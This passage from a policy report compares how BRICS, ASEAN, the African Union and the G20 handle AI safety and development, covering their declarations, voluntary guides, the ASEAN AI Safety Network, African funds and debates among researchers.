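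The critics' best point is that AI can harm people who have no access to it. If someone used a frontier model to make a pathogen, the disease would reach villages where nobody has ever used a chatbot, and their clinics would be among the least able to cope. A cyberattack on a payment network would hurt people who had no part in building the attacker's tools. Leaving out safety in the narrow sense therefore does not serve the people India wanted to bring in.

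The omission matters more at this summit because few other meetings bring the American and Chinese governments together with the heads of the leading AI companies, and because governments created the series to discuss severe risks. A defender of India could reply that the scientific work continues elsewhere, and that stronger language might have driven away the United States. The second reply is plausible, though no published draft shows that India proposed such language and was refused. India's case justifies the six pillars it built around development, but it doesn't explain why the seventh could not include a sentence acknowledging the *International AI Safety Report*.

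### The summit on the five questions

| Question | AI Impact Declaration | Company commitments and Trusted AI Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | No: only "potential security aspects" | No |
| Testing of models required? | No | Partly: companies promised more evaluation across languages |
| Incidents reported? | No | No: usage data in aggregate only |
| Evaluating body created? | No | No: the commons would supply tools for others to use |
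| Anything binding or verified? | No | No: any reporting is voluntary |

The declaration is weaker than the Bletchley Declaration, which at least named the danger. It also has less substance than the Rio Statement, in which BRICS leaders discussed a range of everyday harms seven months earlier.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest using it to open talks on a shared institution for auditing AI models, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for equipment that few could afford alone. The institution would give developing countries access to testing that mostly takes place inside large companies and a few state institutes. Like the evaluator Ramaphosa proposed, it would depend on access to those companies' models. The United States would also have to tolerate the kind of international institution that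 Kratsios came to New Delhi to oppose.

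## ASEAN's guides and its AI Safety Network

Five countries founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Bangkok in 1967. It now has eleven members, most of them developing countries. Indonesia also belongs to BRICS, and Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are BRICS partner countries.

In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up an AI Safety Network, but in July 2026 it still did not formally exist. Its published plans are about sharing advice and building skills, not evaluating AI. BRICS has no evaluator, and none of its bodies has "safety" in its name.

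### Two voluntary guides

ASEAN began with a written guide, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which its digital ministers endorsed on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Singapore led the drafting, according to ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI for commercial, non-military purposes. Traditional AI classifies data or makes recommendations, for example by scoring loan applications.

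The guide has seven principles, which The National Law Review lists. Security and safety share one of them. The others cover transparency, fairness, reliability, human-centred design, privacy and accountability. The practical advice from ASEAN (2024) has four parts:

1. Set up internal governance, so that somebody in the organisation is responsible for the system.
2. Decide how much human involvement each kind of decision needs.
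3. Manage operations.
4. Communicate with the people the system affects.

One annex contains a template for assessing a system's risks and impact, adapted from one by Singapore's data protection commission. Another describes how six organisations, including the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek and two Singaporean government bodies, govern their own AI.

This advice responds to ordinary risks. The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* mentions biased decisions caused by limited data or poor coding, privacy breaches, and attacks on poorly protected systems.

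In January 2025 the ministers added a second guide, on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that the guide covers deepfakes among other risks and that its voluntary recommendations are mainly for governments.

The second guide comes closer to safety in the narrow sense. ASEAN (2025) includes a section on research into safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and another called "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". BRICS leaders have never used such a heading, although the words "for Future Consideration" suggest that the ministers did not think these risks needed action yet.

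### A chatbot in four languages

Suppose a health insurer in Kuala Lumpur wants a chatbot to answer customers in Malay, Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer, and builds it on a large model rented from an American company. The chatbot uses generative AI, so the second guide also applies, but the first guide's four steps still give the insurer a sensible order of work.

Under the first step, the insurer might put one manager in charge of the chatbot, with the power to switch it off, and ask her to fill in the risk template. Otherwise the medical staff and the software team could each assume the other had checked its answers.

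The second step separates easy questions from dangerous ones. The chatbot can answer on its own when a customer asks what time a clinic opens. If a parent asks whether to double a child's dose of medicine, a nurse should answer, because a mistake could do lasting harm.

For the third step, staff could ask the chatbot the same 500 questions in all four languages. If they found 10 wrong answers in Malay and 60 in Khmer, the insurer could delay the Khmer version. The UN panel's findings on less digitised languages make such a gap quite likely. Staff could also check whether the chatbot reveals one customer's records to another. Finally, the insurer would tell customers that they are talking to a machine and give them a way to complain.

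An insurer that did all this carefully would probably catch bad translations, privacy leaks and many wrong answers, but would be much less likely to catch dangerous abilities in the underlying model. Someone posing as a customer might get help with malicious software in Khmer that the model refuses to give in English. The insurer's staff are checking medical answers, so they have little reason to test for this and may not know how to judge the result. They also cannot examine a model that runs on the supplier's computers.

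The supplier might then change the model a month after launch, which would outdate the insurer's test results. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, argues that governments should settle what suppliers disclose and who responds when a model changes or fails. Under voluntary guidance, the supplier can refuse the insurer's request for this information.

The insurer also has no duty to report a failure, so a hospital in Hanoi that rents the same model might discover the same fault only when it harms a patient there. A company that skips all four steps does not break any ASEAN rule.

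### How the network came about

Malaysia proposed the AI Safety Network, and ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL. ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In its opening lines, they expressed a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

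CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* has the fullest summary of the declaration. The network is voluntary and non-binding, and it will respect national sovereignty. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together, and support national and regional safeguards. The leaders were concerned about misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm, and the members' uneven technical capacity.

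All ASEAN members can take part in the network, and Malaysia expects foreign governments, companies and universities to join in training and research. A permanent secretariat will be based in Kuala Lumpur. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) also describes a planned governing council of senior officials.

Funding is less settled. The leaders asked ministers to work out a "sustainable" model and Malaysia to bring them a formal proposal. The digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, and their long joint statement (ASEAN, 2026) mentions no budget for the network.

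The starting date has slipped too. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, expected the network to be formally established by early 2026 (Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). At the Hanoi meeting, Vietnam's prime minister asked only for it to become "gradually" effective, according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*. By July 2026, Kao was promising that it would be "formally established within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). It is unclear whether that has happened. The delay is not unusual for this kind of body, as the BRICS AI Study Group needed nearly two years to get its terms of reference.

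### Sharing methods, not testing models

ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which the digital ministers adopted on 16 January, is the best evidence of what the network will do. It puts an existing working group on AI governance in charge of "collective safety efforts", with the network in support. Its examples of this work are sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring practical uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company can test a product before it has to meet all the usual rules.

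A sandbox could include safety tests, but the ministers did not ask for any, and their other two examples are about using AI more. According to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia*, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the network's purpose as cooperation on capacity-building, "regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures".

According to the available documents, the network will share methods and help officials learn to regulate. Neither the leaders nor the ministers gave it the task of testing models. Its job therefore differs from that of an AI safety institute, which ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) defines as a state-backed body that evaluates the most advanced models.

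The network's record for 2026 consists mostly of other organisations' plans to work with it. The World Bank included it in a digital work plan for the year. In a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, ministers from Japan and ASEAN agreed to cooperate on AI safety through the working group and the network. They also want AI models that respect the languages and cultures of ASEAN's members. Such models would help with problems like the insurer's faulty Khmer.

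Most of ASEAN's other AI work in 2026 has been about small businesses. The Philippines, which chairs ASEAN this year, proposed an AI hub for them, and the leaders welcomed the proposal in May, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026). In July, Kao said officials were also preparing a leaders' declaration on AI and the growth of small businesses for the November summit.

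### Singapore's expertise and Malaysia's secretariat

Singapore has contributed most of the technical content. It led the work on the first guide and supplied the model for the risk template. It also has its own AI safety institute, but the ministers gave the institute no role in the Hanoi declaration.

That seems like a missed opportunity. Singapore's specialists could test a widely used model together with native speakers from Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam, then share the results through the network. This would be much cheaper than building eleven national laboratories, and it would give the insurer in Kuala Lumpur information it cannot produce alone. Members would have to trust Singapore's results, and the developer would have to give the testers enough access.

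Singapore has taken its most ambitious proposal to the United Nations instead. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Under such a convention, governments accept general duties and work out the details in later agreements, as they did on climate change. Balakrishnan wanted common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

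This resembles what Ramaphosa asked of BRICS two weeks earlier. The UN is probably a better place for it than ASEAN, because its members include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair after the Philippines, but the plans it announced in June were about wider use of AI, shared tools and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). It announced them before Balakrishnan's speech, so it may yet add testing.

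Malaysia made the ASEAN AI Safety Network a priority of its 2025 chairmanship and offered to host the secretariat. Its National AI Office has also set up a working group on AI safety, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how governments regulate it (The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026)). Malaysia also called for ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and safeguards (The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026)). Anwar's complaint resembles Lula's warnings about AI and millionaires. It is also in tension with ASEAN's own guides, which let companies decide how much of the advice to follow.

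### Who benefits from voluntary guidance

Critics of voluntary guidance can point to the praise it has received. ASEAN's magazine called the first guide "business-friendly". The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies, praised its "light-touch" approach as "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based" and contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act. This praise doesn't prove that the guide is weak, because companies sometimes welcome rules that are clear and cheap to follow. But a supplier faces no penalty under the guide for keeping its test results private.

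Companies have reacted differently to binding law. Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. It places stricter requirements, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, on riskier systems. According to Kashyap, two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium, saying companies needed more time to comply. Vietnam had already given existing systems a year to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance.

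The main argument against a common ASEAN law is that the members are too different. Singapore can staff a safety institute, while Timor-Leste joined ASEAN only in October 2025 (Centre for International Law, *CIL ASEAN News Update*, 2025) and is one of the poorest countries in the region. A law strict enough to add anything in Singapore might be impossible to enforce in Timor-Leste.

The digital ministers made a version of this argument in January 2026, when they welcomed "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks" so that each government could choose measures to fit its priorities and readiness. The recommendations they welcomed came from a project that gathered the views of leading companies. Flexibility may well suit poorer governments, but it also benefits industry, which helped shape the advice.

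Differences in capacity are a good reason to avoid a detailed regional law on the European model, but a weaker reason to avoid a small common duty, such as telling the other members when a regulator withdraws an AI system for causing harm. Even a ministry with few specialists could read such a notice and act on it.

ASEAN has the means to do this. Its regional computer emergency response team has run a platform for sharing information on cyber threats since May 2025, and every member was connected by the time of the Hanoi meeting. Its members can also agree to binding rules, and have finished negotiating a legally binding digital economy agreement that covers cooperation on AI. They planned to sign it in November 2026. The duty to send such notices could have been included in that agreement or a later one.

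### The guides and the network on the five questions

| Question | The two guides | AI Safety Network |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | Partly: "frontier and systemic risks", for future consideration | No: misinformation, fraud and cross-border harm |
| Testing of models required? | No | No |
| Incidents reported? | No duty to report | No: cyber threats only, through a separate body |
| Evaluating body created? | No | No: it supports officials and shares methods |
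| Anything binding or verified? | No | No |

Three ASEAN members (Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore) had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kao went further in Shanghai in July 2026, speaking of a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". A network that shares good practice on infrastructure has no obvious way to prevent AI from surpassing or replacing humans.

ASEAN is still ahead of BRICS in one respect, because its guides contain practical steps for ordinary companies to take before they deploy an AI system. The digital ministers could make more use of the network when they meet in Brunei in January 2027, for example by asking it to run a joint test of one popular model in the region's languages.

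## The African Union's AI strategy and the G20 under South Africa

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states, including the BRICS members Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa. In July 2024 it adopted an AI strategy that recommends more safety measures than any BRICS text, such as public registers of AI incidents and a board to review plans for large AI systems. Most of these measures do not seem to have been put into practice yet, and neither does the $60 billion fund that African ministers announced in Kigali in April 2025. Later that year South Africa made the case for more computing power in Africa to the G20, a group of major economies, which encouraged the idea but committed no money.

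### The shortage behind the strategy

In 2023 Africa had about 15% of the world's people but 1.8% of its 5,364 large data centres, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Those roughly 97 centres met about a tenth of the continent's demand. Africa's share of global data centre capacity is less than 1%, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Although the two shares come from different years, together they suggest that African data centres are smaller than average.

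There is no comparable figure for Africa's share of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. The UN panel estimated in 2026 that the United States and China account for 90% of it, which leaves about 10% for the rest of the world.

Electricity is an even more basic obstacle. More than 600 million Africans have none, according to the G20 leaders' declaration (2025), and outages are so common that many operators use generators as their main source of power. A government in this position cannot train a frontier model and would struggle to test one, since running a large model thousands of times requires the same kind of machines as training. Some of the development aid African governments request is therefore also needed for doing safety work at home.

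### How the AU wrote its strategy

African communications ministers asked for a working group on AI in 2019, partly to prepare a common African position. In November 2023 they approved an outline for a strategy. The AU's Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, then told the AU Commission to write the strategy quickly. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft in May, and the Council adopted the final text in Accra, Ghana, in July.

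UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gave technical and financial support, according to the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). UNESCO's influence probably helps explain why so much of the final text is about ethics, since the text refers repeatedly to the agency's recommendation on AI ethics and its methods for assessing AI systems.

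The strategy has five focus areas: using AI's benefits, reducing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating across borders and attracting investment. The AU lists fifteen areas for action under these headings. Most concern adoption, skills, data, start-ups and finance, and technical standards for safety and security are eleventh on the list.

The AU plans to carry out its strategy from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, which ends this month, the AU and its members were to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and create an advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The timetable is slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, although few African governments could have moved much faster with the staff they had.

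### Everyday harms and one mention of existential risk

The drafters describe the risks to Africa in some detail. Severe risks from advanced AI appear among them only briefly.

| Risk | Concern in the strategy | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Developers train systems on data from rich countries | Impact assessments; rewards for people who find faults |
| Surveillance | Governments or others may watch citizens unlawfully | Data protection; independent oversight bodies |
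| Job loss | Automation may raise unemployment and inequality | Labour market studies; retraining |
| Loss of languages | English-language models threaten linguistic diversity | AI tools and digital texts in African languages |
| Dependence on foreign firms | A few companies hold most data on Africans; foreign AI may weaken sovereignty | Investment by African governments and companies |
| Severe risks from advanced AI | "Future planetary and existential risks" | AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates |

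The phrase about existential risks appears near the end of the strategy, in a recommendation on taking part in global governance. The strategy does not explain what the risks are or how they might arise. Still, the AU's foreign ministers accepted the phrase a year before the Rio Statement, and BRICS leaders have never used the word "existential" about AI in a joint text.

The strategy's section on AI safety is mostly about computer security. It defines safe and secure systems as ones that unauthorised people cannot enter and that do not leak data. Its list of threats, taken from a British government paper on generative AI, includes cyberattacks, fraud, images of child abuse, false media, and faults in critical infrastructure. The section does not discuss systems that escape their operators' control without an intruder.

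The AU's strategy covers autonomous weapons, whereas BRICS leaders limited the Rio Statement to civilian AI. The strategy also warns that AI could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting one. Each side would see the other preparing and prepare more itself. The AU wants an expert group to study AI's effects on peace and security.

Several of the proposed remedies are also stronger than anything in a BRICS declaration:

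- A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies.
- Governments would keep public registers of the AI systems in use, the people affected and "any incidents that occur", with instructions for making a complaint.
- Independent national bodies would oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and provide redress.
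- A centre of excellence would analyse safety and security risks, and the AU would hold a yearly conference on them.

The ethics board is the most ambitious idea and the hardest to apply to frontier AI. American and Chinese laboratories could build their models without its approval. Unless African governments required that approval before the models could be sold in their countries, the board would mostly review the work of African researchers, who have less computing power than those laboratories and are less likely to build anything dangerous.

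### The Kigali declaration

Fifty-two countries, the AU and the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. The signatories included all three African members of BRICS. The technology firm Qhala, Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre coordinated the text with support from the Gates Foundation, according to *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) in the Kenyan newspaper The Star.

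Most of the declaration, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is about building an AI industry. The signatories promised computing infrastructure for every region of the continent, regional data centres on a fast network, and affordable access for universities and start-ups. A $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and charitable money to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. The signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council and a scientific panel to study AI's risks and opportunities.

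On safety, the signatories wrote that "safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm" and to protect privacy, ethics and transparency. In the preamble, they acknowledged the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so this was a small step towards it for the others. But the signatories did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, and the fund's listed purposes do not include safety research.

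The declaration's main weakness is that it assigns no one a share of the $60 billion. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* praises its ambition but calls it "very, very fluffy in parts".

### What exists at the end of 2026

Smart Africa's board set up the Africa AI Council in November 2025 with 15 members, as allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) announced. Seven are ministers, none of them from an African BRICS member. The eight independent members include a specialist in African languages, a University of Pretoria professor, and employees of Google, Microsoft and Orange. These companies know the infrastructure well, but their presence makes it awkward for the council to advise governments on how to rely less on foreign suppliers.

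The Africa AI Council first met in person in Barcelona, alongside a telecommunications trade fair (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*). Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director of emerging technologies and AI, outlined progress on coordinating policy, training and partnerships to speed up AI adoption. The council's six working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (Africapreneurs, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the two organisations launched a network of experts to help these groups with specific problems, but gave no date for the first project. Safety could fit under governance, though nobody has said that it does.

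There is no public sign that anyone has paid into the $60 billion fund. Other plans have appeared beside it:

- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting an "AI 10 Billion" initiative in five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*.
- Akinwumi Adesina, the bank's former president, has proposed a separate $10 billion fund, as Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, reports.
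- Morocco plans a $256 million fund for start-ups so that it can develop AI at home rather than import it, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*.

Adesina would have had less reason to propose a new continental fund if the first one were already paying out.

Six African countries had their own AI strategies when the AU adopted its plan: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Exactly how many have adopted one since is unclear, but two years later *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on African AI policy, found that the overwhelming majority of African countries still had no strategy or governing framework.

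The African Union reported holding a dialogue on AI and prosperity in Ethiopia in 2025, with participants from more than 40 countries. But no public evidence has turned up of the AU's ethics board or its centre of excellence on safety. In August 2025 African researchers were still asking for a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security, which suggests that the conference promised a year earlier had not begun.

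### South Africa's year in the G20 chair

South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025 and created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The AU had joined the G20 two years earlier, so the group had two African members.

The task force met in Cape Town in September. In the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa reported agreement on the need for better data, AI in public services, research cooperation and material in local languages. Deepfakes received the most specific discussion of any risk. Some members attended a workshop on detecting them and labelling AI-generated content. The task force also welcomed both of the UN's 2024 resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China.

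Its main product for the continent was the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform that the AU developed with South Africa. G20 members can use it to help African countries with computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure. In the chair's statement, the commitment reads "We will promote access to computing power in African countries". In the text from the leaders' meeting in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November, this became "We encourage the promotion of access". Contributions of money and expertise are voluntary in both texts.

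The G20 leaders devoted four paragraphs to AI. They wanted to share its benefits fairly and "mitigate risks", and listed twelve matters that governments must address to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Safety is sixth on the list, between regulation and human oversight, and the others include human rights, bias and privacy. The leaders named no severe risk and proposed no tests. Ten months later, Ramaphosa, who had chaired the summit, spoke to BRICS leaders about biological weapons and loss of control. Either his view had changed or he had not thought the G20 would accept such language.

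Even this mild text lacked full support. allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) reports that President Trump was absent and that Argentina opposed the declaration. The initiative therefore began without clear backing from the United States, which has most of the world's advanced computing power.

### Researchers who want a larger part in safety

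*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by a group of African researchers, makes the case for a safety programme. It reports that only 26.8% of the states measured had taken concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. African countries had teams that respond to cyberattacks, but none had an AI safety institute. The paper proposes an institute for the continent, along with public education, a policy centred on the human rights of the most vulnerable, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and the yearly AU forum.

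Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, address severe risks more directly. They discuss biological attacks, loss of control and human extinction, and expect advanced AI to hurt Africa disproportionately. They argue that countries outside international safety forums miss information they would not otherwise receive. A month after the Kigali summit, they asked the new council for an expert working group on safety and security, to be followed by a permanent regional task force that would check whether deployed models meet African standards. The council's six groups do not include one on safety and security.

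*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* also finds that African governments tend to lead with opportunity and neglect risk. The essay argues that if they do so partly because they think more safety means less innovation, they should recognise that this trade-off is "largely artificial". Testing a product in Hausa or Amharic, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. The trade-off is more real for a small ministry's budget, because money spent on an evaluator cannot be spent on computers or teachers.

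### Researchers who put present harms first

Other researchers start from harms that people already suffer. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* focuses on the absence of African languages and values from frontier models, the working conditions of people who produce AI data, and Africa's role as a source of minerals. Research on whether a future model might resist shutdown would not help a worker who labels violent images for low pay and needs the protection of labour law.

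*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of harm to Black communities rather than of African policy, examined 2,182 safety papers and found that none named Black communities. The papers usually described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, but not who gets hurt. Work on documented harms in health care, hiring and speech recognition was mostly labelled "ethics". The authors fear that as safety displaces ethics at leading conferences, developers will stop testing for these harms.

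Only 28 of the papers in the study, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk, which does not support the simplest version of the complaint, that the subject takes up everyone's time. But papers are only one measure of attention. The study argues that catastrophic risk is central to the field's beliefs and to the frameworks that determine which evaluations developers build. It was also the subject that brought governments to Bletchley.

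The two camps agree on more than their priorities suggest. Wiaterek and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu, an example of the language gap in safeguards that the UN panel also described. The same neglect of Zulu produces more false answers for ordinary users, so one good set of Zulu tests would serve both camps. They would still disagree about loss of control, which has no local version that an African laboratory could fix cheaply.

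### The AU, Kigali and G20 texts on the five questions

| Question | AU strategy | Kigali declaration | G20 leaders' declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | Partly: "existential risks", without explanation | No | No |
| Testing of models required? | No, but the AU recommends impact assessments and review of large systems | No | No |
| Incidents reported? | Recommended, through public registers | No | No |
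| Evaluating body created? | No: an ethics board and a safety centre proposed | No: the council and scientific panel would advise | No |
| Anything binding or verified? | No, though the AU plans to monitor progress and review it in 2027 | No | No |

The incident registers are the part of the AU's plan that governments could most easily start now. A register needs a public web page, a few officials and a rule that ministries report failures in the systems they buy. Countries without a supercomputer or reliable electricity could still keep a register.

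## Why these forums put development and access first

BRICS, the Group of 77, ASEAN and the African Union differ in size, wealth and procedure, but their members all write more about obtaining AI than about preventing its worst outcomes. There are five plausible reasons. Most members do not build frontier models, so access is their pressing problem. They fear that safety rules and export controls will block that access. The forums include rivals and decide by consensus, so their texts keep only what no member opposes. Members may deal with safety at home instead, or they may use "safety" in a wider sense.

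### Most members do not build frontier models

The United States and China build most of the world's leading models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers countries without a frontier developer, including Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. These governments have to regulate models made abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. A minister in Brasília can fund computers, train teachers and decide what hospitals buy, but has little influence over how a laboratory in California trains a model. Anton Leicht, an analyst cited in the paper, concludes that such countries can do most by governing how people deploy AI.

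At first sight, African governments' documents fit this explanation. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, two researchers hand-coded 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development high in all fourteen strategies. They rated the emphasis on safety high in two (Nigeria's and Morocco's), low in six and in between in the other six.

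Poverty alone is unlikely to explain why some governments neglect AI safety. If it did, the poorest should neglect it most, but the strategies of Ethiopia and Rwanda rate medium-high on safety, while that of Egypt, a richer country, rates low. These ratings are the judgement of two people, however, and Ethiopia's speeches score low even though its strategy does not.

Britain is also on the list of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, because the study counts developers by where they have their headquarters, but it still started the safety summits. China builds frontier models and leads the campaign for access. Kenya and Nigeria, which build none, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

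A country's position in the AI industry explains why its government wants access, but not why it would leave out severe risks. Countries that use AI but don't build it have good reason to care how others build it. For example, a model's training data and safety tuning largely determine whether it can produce sexual images of children, and a country that regulates only the use of AI has to deal with the results.

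### Fear of being shut out

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. The United Arab Emirates had to accept American conditions on its suppliers when Microsoft invested in G42. Governments that have seen this may suspect that the next restriction will be justified on safety grounds.

Others worry about rules they had no part in writing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American and the others were rich. None came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers in 2025, after negotiators had finished the text.

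A country that depends on foreign technology may also hesitate to regulate its suppliers, for example because it hopes one of them will build a data centre there. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using data that local researchers collected for November 2023 to September 2025. When a developing country had a framework covering one of the index's topics, it was non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in developed countries. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword that developing countries lack bargaining power rather than legal skill.

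The gap between 78% and 42% probably overstates the difference in political will. The researchers accepted European Union laws as evidence for each member state, so the EU's AI Act raises the binding share of many rich countries. The index also covers subjects such as gender equality, AI literacy and workers' rights, so readers can learn little from it about frontier models in particular.

Peru shows that a country with modest leverage can still pass binding rules. Its September 2025 decree covers 13 of the index's indicators, more than any other developing country's. The decree bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires human review of AI-based systems, as well as a human rights assessment before anyone uses high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education.

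Countries that fear rules written by others also have a reason to write their own. Ramaphosa drew that conclusion when he asked BRICS for both safeguards and sovereign capacity. That fear cannot explain the lack of incident reporting, because requiring members to tell each other about serious AI failures would not deprive anyone of chips or models.

### What rivals can agree on

According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, who represents his country in BRICS negotiations, said the group's AI talks aim to align national positions and shared principles, not to set binding standards. He also said that no common BRICS rules on AI exist yet.

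Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, see this as a method rather than a failure. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus". In their version, states with different interests accept the same general principle because each can read it in its own way. China, which controls online content strictly, and Brazil, whose government emphasises human rights, can both accept "sovereignty".

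The three researchers searched BRICS summit declarations from 2020 to 2025 by hand for words related to three concepts, with some checks between coders.

| Concept | Mentions in the whole declaration, 2020 and 2025 | Mentions in passages on AI and digital technology, 2020 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 10 and 13 | 0 and 2 |
| Inclusiveness | 11 and 32 | 1 and 3 |
| Fairness | 5 and 37 | 0 and 1 |

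Agonnoude and colleagues conclude that BRICS has brought sovereignty into its technology policy. Two mentions of sovereignty are weak evidence for that, especially since the 2025 declaration is longer than the 2020 one. More importantly, they did not count "safety" or "risk", so their figures cannot show whether those subjects received less attention.

Other researchers on BRICS have a similar focus. Queiroz and Direito (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in Brics Countries*, used content-analysis software to study AI documents from ten members and organised their work around technological and digital sovereignty. Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, finds the members' approaches to sovereignty "diverse but convergent". He adds that enlargement has increased both the group's bargaining power and the differences between its members'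 laws.

The need for consensus probably explains much of the vague wording. It explains the silence on severe risks less well, because nobody is known to have objected to mentioning them. When the foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in May 2026, they were divided over a war. BRICS communications ministers accepted the word "singularity" in 2024, and the African Union, which has more than five times as many members as BRICS, had also accepted "existential risks".

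China's new AI organisation, WAICO, suggests that BRICS would not necessarily do more on safety if it started voting. WAICO's Council can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, yet WAICO's members have given it almost no safety work. The comparison is imperfect because the founding agreement still had to suit every government that signed it.

### Safety rules at home

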